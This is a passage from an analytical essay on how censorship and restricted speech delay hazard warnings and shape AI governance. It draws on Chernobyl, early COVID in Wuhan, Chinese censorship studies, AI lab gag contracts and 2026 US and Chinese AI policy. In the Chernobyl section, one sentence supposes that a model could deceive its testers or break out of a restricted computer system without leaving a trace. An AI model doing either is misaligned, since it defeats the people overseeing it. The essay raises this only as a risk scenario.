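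In democracies they found the opposite, since voters can use the information to remove a government peacefully. Their book *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* adds that coups are less likely in more open autocracies, perhaps because a ruling elite stays united when it fears a revolt. Some autocrats may therefore gain from disclosure. The research covers economic statistics, but a report of a poisoned river or a leaking laboratory should have a similar effect, since many people would also learn from it at the same time that they share a grievance.

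### What Chinese censors removed

If rulers fear coordination more than criticism, their censors should target posts that could help people act together more than posts that criticise the government. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested this on social media in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could read them, and later checked which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors had removed about 13 percent.

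They then identified the event behind each of 87 sudden jumps in the number of posts on a topic, and compared the share of posts removed during the jump with the share removed at other times. The share was 27 percentage points higher on average for events that involved protests, crowds, or people known for organising them. It was 1 point lower for government policy and 4 points lower for other news. Censors removed posts about protests whether the posts supported or attacked the government, while harsh criticism of leaders and policies often survived.

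Some of these events concerned hazards, and the contrast was sharp even between posts on related subjects.

| Hazard | Censors removed far more posts than usual | Little or no extra removal |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Villagers' anger over children poisoned near battery factories in Jiangsu | New environmental rules on lead |
| Radiation after the Fukushima accident | A rush to buy salt in Zhejiang, which people wrongly thought would protect them | China's decision to put its nuclear programme on hold |

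The lead poisoning case is more worrying because parents elsewhere with sick children could have used the information in the posts. These reported that hospitals had refused to give patients their test results and that villagers had gathered at a factory to demand answers. Censors also worked fast. After a crash on the Shanghai subway in September 2011, they made most of their deletions within 24 hours of each post.

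The three researchers could not see posts that software had blocked before publication, so they ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 posts to 100 Chinese sites. Each account submitted its posts in pairs, one about a protest or similar event and one about ordinary policy. One post in each pair supported the government and the other attacked it. The researchers randomly chose which post supported the government, the order of the two posts and the particular events they covered. Writing about protests and similar events raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, while attacking the government rather than supporting it made no clear difference.

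They also found that software on 66 of the sites held some posts for review. It held 40 percent of all their posts, and 63 percent of those never appeared, so about a quarter of what they wrote was blocked before anyone else could read it. The software seemed to match keywords and was poor at telling dangerous posts from harmless ones, so it could block a hazard report because of a single word.

Neither study covers people who were too frightened to write, and both predate tighter controls. In September 2013 China's highest court ruled that a false and defamatory post could lead to prison if 500 people shared it. Scholars also disagree about the motive for censorship. *Dilemma of Criticism* presents two rival explanations, that the Communist Party censors to prevent protest and that it bans news which threatens its legitimacy. A serious accident could both provoke protest and threaten the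 Party's legitimacy.

The studies imply that a government may leave up a complaint about a careless official but delete a warning that worries a whole town. The most useful hazard reports are especially at risk of deletion because they tell many people in one place that they face the same danger. The government can still read the reports it deletes, but neighbouring towns and foreign governments usually cannot.

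### Chernobyl

The designers of the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, knew it had a dangerous flaw. In 1975 an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad damaged part of the core. Tests in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods, which are meant to shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Nobody had properly explained this to the operators on duty at Chernobyl.

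At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a badly run safety test, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant pressed the shutdown button and the reactor exploded. The plant's ordinary radiation meters could show no more than 3.6 roentgens an hour, and managers reported that figure to their superiors as the true level. The authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, about 36 hours after the explosion, without telling the wider public about the accident.

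On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, but measurements elsewhere and the wind direction showed that the source was in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. May Day parades went ahead in Kyiv three days later, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May.

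Each day of delay mattered because much of the early danger came from radioactive iodine, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Children absorbed it by drinking contaminated milk. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who had been children or teenagers in the most affected areas, and radiation probably caused a large share of them. Poland, also under communist rule, detected the fallout with its own instruments and began giving children protective iodine on 29 April, reaching more than 10 million of them.

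Secrecy made the consequences of the Chernobyl accident worse. It is less clear how much secrecy contributed to the accident itself, since bad design and broken rules might have been enough to cause it. Other countries found out quickly because their instruments detected radiation that had crossed their borders. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk produced no such signal abroad, and the Soviet Union denied it for years. A failure inside an AI laboratory may be more like Sverdlovsk, because a model could deceive its testers or break out of a restricted computer system without leaving anything for other countries to detect.

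### The first weeks in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that a patient had a SARS coronavirus. SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. She sent the report to a colleague, and it spread among the city's doctors. At 17:43 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, told a private group of former classmates that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from a seafood market. About an hour later he added that the virus was a coronavirus of a type not yet identified and suggested that his classmates warn their families, according to China Heritage's *On the Third Anniversary of the Passing of Dr. Li Wenliang*.

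On 3 January, police questioned Li and made him sign a letter calling his message illegal, according to China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020). Human Rights in China quotes a police notice about eight people who had posted "false information online without verification". The police had a point about accuracy, since the disease was not SARS, but early warnings are often partly wrong because the people who give them have seen only a few cases. A rule that punishes unverified claims will therefore punish many useful warnings. In late January, China's Supreme People's Court published an article that made a similar argument, saying it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the rumour and started wearing masks.

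The outbreak itself was publicly known despite Li's reprimand. Wuhan's health commission mentioned cases of viral pneumonia on its website on 31 December, and the World Health Organization's office in China picked up the notice that day, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021). The authorities then restricted further information, above all about whether the disease spread between humans.

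A streaming platform, a national agency and local officials all restricted information about the outbreak. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab later found that the platform, YY, began blocking phrases such as "unknown Wuhan pneumonia" on 31 December. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission, according to the Chinese magazine *Caixin*. Wuhan reported no new cases for most of the period from 6 to 17 January, when the city and its province were holding their annual political meetings. After SARS, China had built an online system that let hospitals report directly to Beijing, but local health officials told hospitals to report through them instead.

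On 20 January a government adviser, Zhong Nanshan, said on television that people were infecting one another, and Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January. The city's mayor later said he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information. If so, the central government's rules slowed the warning, and local officials were not the only ones to blame.

Li died of the disease on 7 February, and his death caused widespread public anger. On 19 March a national inquiry called the letter improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised, as Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reported. The inquiry treated the case as a mistake by one police station. In a statement issued with its findings, officials stressed that Li was a party member and accused "hostile forces" of making him a hero of opposition. Doctors could learn from this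 that Li had been right, but they had no assurance that they could safely send a similar message.

### What three weeks were worth

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimated what earlier action would have achieved. The researchers used records of smartphone users' movements to simulate the spread of the virus within and between 340 Chinese cities. They then shifted the dates of China's actual measures, such as isolating patients, restricting travel and reducing contact, earlier or later. The table applies the resulting percentages to their central estimate of 114,325 cases in mainland China by 29 February 2020.

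| Start of measures | Change in cases | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer | 6,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer | 16,000 |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer | 39,000 |
| Actual dates | none | 114,000 |
| One week later | 3 times as many | 343,000 |

The estimate for acting one week earlier is the least certain, with the middle half of estimates ranging from 50 to 82 percent fewer cases. Lai and colleagues also warn that they probably missed many mild infections. Their model does not cover the rest of the world, so it cannot show whether earlier action would have prevented the pandemic.

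The table shows the effect of delay, whatever caused it. Acting three weeks before the lockdown would have meant acting on 2 January, when even a completely open government would have had little evidence of human-to-human spread and might have hesitated to close a city of 11 million people just before the New Year holiday. If free discussion had brought the measures forward by one week, the benefit would still have been large, but nobody has shown how much of the delay censorship caused. An independent panel set up by the World Health Organization concluded more cautiously that the Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January. The Journal (2021) reported that the panel also criticised the organization, whose emergency committee did not meet until 22 January.

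Many freer countries also reacted slowly, because free speech can bring a warning to a government's attention without making the government act. By the end of January 2020 the alarm was public, and the World Health Organization had declared its highest level of emergency. So many governments still did little in February that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called it a "lost month" (Medical Xpress, 2021).

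### Is an AI accident likelier in China?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this history to AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They argued that China is very ambitious in AI, lax about technological hazards, and prone to mismanaging crises. Officials who fear blame hide early failures, so engineers elsewhere cannot learn from those failures. A government that puts its image first also responds late. An accident would then be more likely and harder to contain.

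Drexel and Kelley's claim that secrecy slows the response to disasters is better supported than their claim that accidents are more frequent in China. At Chernobyl and in Wuhan, secrecy slowed the response to a disaster that had already begun. Supporting the claim about frequency would require comparing China's accident rate with those of other countries doing similar work. A list of disasters doesn't provide that comparison, and closed states' records are incomplete because, as Drexel and Kelley argue, secrecy hides accidents.

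Later developments have weakened the claim that China takes the hazards lightly. In August 2024 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described how quickly concern about extreme AI risks had spread among Chinese scientists and officials. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that included testing their models for dangerous abilities. China's technical standard for generative AI already covered some of these abilities. Since November 2025 Chinese network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. But these reports go to the government, so they do little to ensure that a foreign laboratory, or even another Chinese company, hears about the failure.

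Chinese aviation shows that a closed state can run a dangerous technology safely. After a series of crashes in the 1990s and early 2000s, China tightened its rules with help from American regulators and manufacturers. Its airlines then went more than eleven years without a major fatal crash, from August 2010 to March 2022. They had strong reasons to be careful, since they used foreign aircraft, flew to foreign airports and had to meet international standards. The authorities became secretive again after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. Three years later they had still not published a final report, although international rules call for one within a year if possible.

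AI has no system of foreign inspection comparable to aviation's, and a powerful model is much closer to a state secret than a passenger jet is. China may therefore be worse at sharing the lessons of an AI accident than at preventing one. The United States has long been home to most frontier AI companies, so the first serious accident with a new kind of system could easily happen there.

### Hidden hazards in open societies

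Democracies have hidden nuclear accidents and faults too. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in northern England caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The British government stopped sales of local milk within days, which the Soviet government failed to do in time after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full technical report, partly because he feared it would harm plans for nuclear cooperation with the United States. The report remained secret until 1988.

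In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected a reactor at Fukushima for General Electric, told the Japanese government that Tepco, the reactor's owner, had hidden signs of damage. The regulator gave Tepco Sugaoka's name and took two years to make the matter public. Tepco then admitted falsifying safety records, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

Warnings can also fail to get through when people aren't afraid to speak. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. A few months later Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had built the reactor, warned his colleagues that the same mistake could destroy a core, but the company failed to pass his warning on to its customers. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake, and about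 half of the reactor's core melted.

Free speech did not prevent any of these failures, because the information was inside a company or government and no journalist knew to ask about it. It helped afterwards, when reporters and official investigators could uncover what had happened and operators of other plants could learn from it. As a result, researchers know about far more failures in open societies than in closed ones, which makes it difficult to compare the two fairly.

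### Silence at AI companies

AI companies have used contracts to restrict what their staff can say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Some agreements also forbade those who signed from mentioning that the agreement existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the terms.

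The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. An employee who warned that a model was dangerous could therefore have had less protection than one who reported fraud.

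California responded with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The main protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer outside that group who notices a danger may have to rely on older laws. The law does not give anyone a general right to go to the press.

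The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports in November 2025. China's work safety law also provides rewards for people who report serious hazards to the authorities. But a Chinese engineer whose report goes unanswered has no independent newspaper or court to turn to. An American engineer can usually turn to either, but risks a lawsuit and a damaged career by doing so.

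### When publication is the danger

Some information about hazards can help people cause them. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the work.

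Those who favoured full publication said that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, and that other scientists had to be able to check the results. They also doubted that anyone could share the details with thousands of legitimate researchers without the details reaching other people. The board's supporters replied that the benefits were uncertain, while a single misuse or laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

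A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable system for limited sharing. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by June. Although the Netherlands ranks near the top of press freedom rankings, its government had briefly controlled the publication of Fouchier's paper by requiring him to obtain an export licence before sending it to an American journal.

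Reporting accidents freely doesn't require publishing every detail. A laboratory can announce that a virus has escaped, and where, without explaining how to make it. Software researchers often tell a manufacturer about a security flaw first and publish it about 90 days later, which gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw and a deadline. An AI company could similarly tell a regulator that its model had helped a tester design a pathogen, while keeping the tester's instructions secret.

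Any government that wants to hide an accident can claim that publishing the details would be dangerous. Outsiders can judge that claim only if someone independent of the government has seen the withheld details. The American board in the H5N1 dispute consisted largely of scientists from outside the government, and its members could disagree in public. Li Wenliang's classmates had no such body to consult when the police told them his warning was false.

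## What happens to pressure for rules when public debate is restricted

After a warning reaches the public, the government still has to act on it. In an open society, pressure to act usually starts when an expert speaks out and journalists report the warning. Campaign groups then keep raising the issue after news coverage fades, and politicians respond because they want votes.

Public protest helped bring about a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In the 1950s these tests spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into milk and then into children's bones. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year a citizens' group in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth, which showed that strontium levels were rising. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women went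 on a one-day strike against the tests, and in 1963 the US Senate approved the ban by 80 votes to 19. The Cuban missile crisis also contributed, because it had frightened the American and Soviet governments.

The Soviet Union signed the same treaty without any such movement, and its scientists could object only in private. In July 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note urging him not to resume testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests, and the tests began again that September. A government can therefore accept a rule without public pressure, but Sakharov had nobody else to turn to once Khrushchev had refused.

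### Why silence is hard to interpret

When nobody in a country objects to a technology, people may approve of it or may be afraid to complain. The economist Timur Kuran called the second case preference falsification, in which people under pressure publicly say something other than what they privately want. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people weigh the relief of speaking honestly against the likely punishment, and that the danger falls as more people speak.

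Kuran illustrated this with a group of ten people. One will object whatever the others do. The other nine will join only once they see 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 objectors, respectively. Only the first person speaks, so the group looks content. Suppose one of the two people waiting for two objectors becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one. That makes two objectors, which brings in a third, and the process continues until nine of the ten are objecting, though their private opinions have hardly changed.

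This is why revolts can surprise even the people who take part. In a poll of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 percent said the peaceful revolution had completely surprised them. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid restrictions that few had openly opposed until then. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the virus was already spreading despite them and the economy was suffering.

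Kuran's theory shows that hidden opposition is possible, but not that it exists in a particular case. Suppose an observer wants to know whether half of a population worries about AI or only a tenth. In an open society, one in five worried people might say so publicly. If 100 randomly chosen people then raised no objection, their silence would be about 5,000 times more likely if a tenth were worried than if half were. If fear means that only one worried person in a thousand speaks, the same silence is just 1.04 times more likely, so it gives the observer almost no reason to favor either answer.

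People who hide their opinions also hide their reasons, so others may come to sincerely support a policy because they have never heard an argument against it. This can happen in free countries too, for example when a company uses contracts to keep its engineers silent.

A government that restricts speech has trouble interpreting silence too. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which citizens who expect punishment censor themselves or use coded language, leaving censorship software with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes this weakness will help dissidents. The same self-censorship makes it hard for Chinese leaders to find out whether their public would prefer AI to develop more slowly.

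### What Chinese readers learn about AI risk

Chinese media do discuss the danger that AI could escape human control. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that covered four American essays on advanced AI. All four essays predict that AI will surpass humans within a few years and treat competition between the United States and China as a central theme.

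| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through a huge government-backed project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | An imagined US–China race could lead to superintelligence | More than 20 |
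| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, which societies can defend against | More than 20 |

In 85 percent of the sources, the writer took no position on Amodei's essay. The coverage was mostly serious and often sympathetic. One popular technology account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he supports American controls on chip exports to China. The articles on his essay and on "AI 2027" probably had more than a million readers each, and a state-owned news site, The Paper, covered both.

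Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing. The share was 60 percent among sources covering "AI 2027", whose plot is hard to summarise without the race, and 18 percent among those covering Amodei's essay, which names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". One abridged timeline of "AI 2027" omitted everything about China.

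Editors probably made these cuts themselves. The original essays are freely available in China, and some Chinese articles discussed the passages about the country, which would be odd if the state had ordered those passages removed. AI Frontiers suggests that editors were censoring themselves and that their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. Earlier experiments found that Chinese censors mainly removed posts that could bring crowds together, and an essay on superintelligence is unlikely to do that.

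The study shows that technically minded Chinese readers can learn about the risk itself, but they are less likely to read that a race between governments makes it worse, or that their own rulers might misuse AI. A citizen would need those arguments to ask whether China should slow down or accept limits.

The study does not show how much of the gap censorship caused, because it has no comparison with other countries. A French technology site might also skip the passages on China. The sample is also small, since 18 percent of the articles on Amodei's essay is only about four. A neutral summary doesn't mean its readers agreed, and the study could not count articles that people were too afraid to write. It also did not look at coverage of risks from China's own AI companies, which might be a more sensitive subject.

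### Advisers instead of a movement

Concern about frontier AI entered Chinese policy through a small group of well-connected experts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces their influence using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The group included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the government; Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; and the scientist Zeng Yi.

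Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms for the science ministry, including that AI stay under human control. In 2023 leading Chinese scientists signed international statements that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. At the Bletchley summit that November, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes, which gave the Chinese scientists a model to copy.

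The experts spoke openly inside China too. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". That month the party's Central Committee set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify which risks. Several Chinese institutions then competed to become the national safety institute.

This led to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. It brought together universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its founding proposals included early warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence. In April 2025 the party's top leaders held a study session on AI, and the official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

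So far CnAISDA has been better at representing China abroad than at restraining Chinese companies. When it began, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own and did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, reversing the order in Chinese. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts were sincerely worried but that the government supported them mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

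This kind of influence depends on the leaders' continued goodwill. Yuri Ovchinnikov had similar access when he urged Soviet leaders to use genetic engineering for weapons, and no outside scientist could publicly challenge his advice. China has been fortunate that some of its best-connected AI experts are worried about catastrophe. If the leaders came to prefer advisers who dismissed the danger, the public might not learn that the advice had changed.

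### The missing critics

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American group that campaigns against authoritarian rule, argued in July 2026 that the absence of visible opposition to AI in China did not amount to public consent. The state, it said, had silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who might have led such opposition (HRF 2026). Its statement relied on *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an article in which the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributed the lack of resistance to "control, not consent".

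Her clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When Lao later warned that a national online identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

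The larger loss is of independent organisations that can campaign for rules. American labour unions, parents and environmental groups campaign against particular uses of AI and sometimes sue the companies. Chinese users can complain online about fraud or lost jobs, and a Chinese court has ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over his job. But Wang argues that the Chinese government has broken up the independent groups that could turn such complaints into lasting pressure.

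Chen and Xu, two researchers at British universities, found that companies and social groups, not only Beijing, shape China's AI rules, according to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. Their finding can be consistent with tight state control, because a government can consult companies and notice public anger while preventing anyone from organising against its decisions.

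The Chinese authorities seem to tolerate warnings about the technology much more readily than objections to how they use it, which is a narrower conclusion than the foundation's. Lao was criticising the state's own surveillance, whereas Yao predicted human extinction on a public stage in Shanghai and kept his position. Silence alone also doesn't support Wang's conclusion that it hardly reflects genuine public consensus. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. As with trust in AI, fear of speaking freely is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

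### The American alarm of autumn 2026

In the United States, one resignation started a national debate. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

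Politicians reacted within days. By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their proposals ranged from a special committee to a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. One senior Democrat, however, thought that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who made them.

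Legislation moved much more slowly. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed little urgency. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that talks between the parties in the Senate had stalled by 29 September.

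That same day Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told the companies in October to report incidents.

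| | Summer 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review of new models | Voluntary | Voluntary; used for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Outside auditors | No public federal commitment | Six companies to hire them by 31 December |
| Minimum internal safety standards | No public federal commitment | Six companies to have them by 31 January 2027 |
| Federal law on frontier AI | None | None, but Congress has three serious bills |

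The alarm probably produced the accord, which came three weeks after Coxon's post. Federal oversight already existed, because an order in June had created the voluntary reviews, though without any power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August the government and the companies agreed on a further voluntary framework, which officials kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). An open society can therefore also make important AI policy out of public view.

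It is also unclear how much the new promises will change. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Officials told Curi (2026), for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that audits and reports to company boards had serious consequences under securities law, which punishes companies that mislead investors. If they are right, a promise that no AI law enforces could still expose a company to lawsuits.

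The proposed laws would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would place government testers inside companies and let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.

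The delay came despite broad public support for rules. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Open debate put the issue on the national agenda within a week, but three months later the president's objections, the election calendar and the industry's influence were still delaying rules.

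### Why the less free power called for global rules

Free debate does not reliably lead governments to seek international rules. In 2026 the United States resisted such rules while China sought them, even though debate is freer in the United States. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and he repeated this at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the new task force, told Curi that "we need to win". China meanwhile promoted its global action plan and founded an international AI organisation.

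The contrast was incomplete. Wong (2026) notes in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that Trump said after meeting Xi in May that they had discussed possible "guardrails". Two countries are also too few to settle the question. The European Union, most of whose members have a freer press than the United States, passed the most extensive AI law. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN resolution calling for talks on autonomous weapons. But American policy changed sharply after Bletchley, so political freedom alone does not determine a country's policy.

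China's calls for cooperation have three plausible explanations, each of which predicts something different.

| Explanation | What China should do if it is true | What China has done |
|---|---|---|
| Its government can act without public pressure | Put binding limits on its own frontier developers | Acted fast on content and emotionally manipulative chatbots; relied largely on voluntary commitments for frontier risks |
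| Its calls cost little at home | Favour general promises without deadlines or inspections | Published an action plan that has neither |
| It is behind and wants to catch up | Seek access to technology and limits that mainly slow the leader | Promoted shared technology and criticised export controls |

The first explanation is partly true. Yao and his colleagues reached the party's leaders without winning an election or outspending a lobby, and the party could impose a limit on training faster than Congress could. It has not done so, and its immediate priority is economic growth. It could also drop a limit just as quickly, because there would be no independent group to defend it.

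A government also risks little by calling for global rules if its citizens cannot punish it for failing to act on them. China has no opposition party to ask why its AI companies escape the controls its diplomats recommend. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes the framework China promotes as built on sovereignty and cooperation between states, with little attention to groups outside government. American promises can also be empty, as the White House accord may show, but journalists and members of Congress can embarrass companies that break them.

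Being behind gives China a further motive to support limits, though not every limit. In July 1963, when China had no nuclear weapons, its government denounced the ban on atmospheric tests as a fraud and called for a world conference on abolishing all nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb 15 months later. China could propose abolition without risk to its own programme because the nuclear powers were certain to refuse, but the test ban would have interrupted that programme. A freeze on frontier AI today could likewise leave China permanently second.

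The last two explanations fit the government's conduct better than the first, although its scientific advisers seem to want rules for their own sake. The United States could help distinguish these motives by proposing that each country let outside experts test its most capable models before release. A government that only wanted to slow its rival would probably refuse, while one that feared losing control of its own systems would have a reason to accept.

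## Whether a closed state's promises can be believed and checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit their most capable AI systems, each would have to decide whether to trust the other. Each might do so because it expected the other's leaders to suffer politically at home if they broke their promise, or because it expected to detect a breach in time to respond. Restricted speech can weaken both reasons for trust.

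### The price of breaking a promise

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 to explain why governments believe some threats and ignore others. A leader who threatens war in public and then backs down looks weak or incompetent, and may lose office. Other governments know this, so they take a public threat more seriously than a private one. Many scholars concluded that democracies make more believable threats, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

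In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many autocracies can also make credible threats. In her account, people inside the regime must be able to remove the leader and must disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is at risk. For example, the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev in 1964 with the help of the KGB, the secret police. A dictator who personally controls the secret police and all senior appointments has much less reason to fear removal.

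Weeks tested this on 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by checking how often the threatened state responded with a military move of its own. A low rate suggests that other states took the threats seriously. The table gives her estimates, adjusted for differences in military power, alliances and other factors.

| State making the threat | Chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
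| One-party state | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

These data may not reliably show whether states believe threats. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out that few of the disputes involved an explicit threat. In a different set of cases, where one state clearly threatened another to make it do something, they found that democracies succeeded no more often than other states. Their work supports Weeks's doubts about a democratic advantage but also makes her ranking of autocracies less certain.

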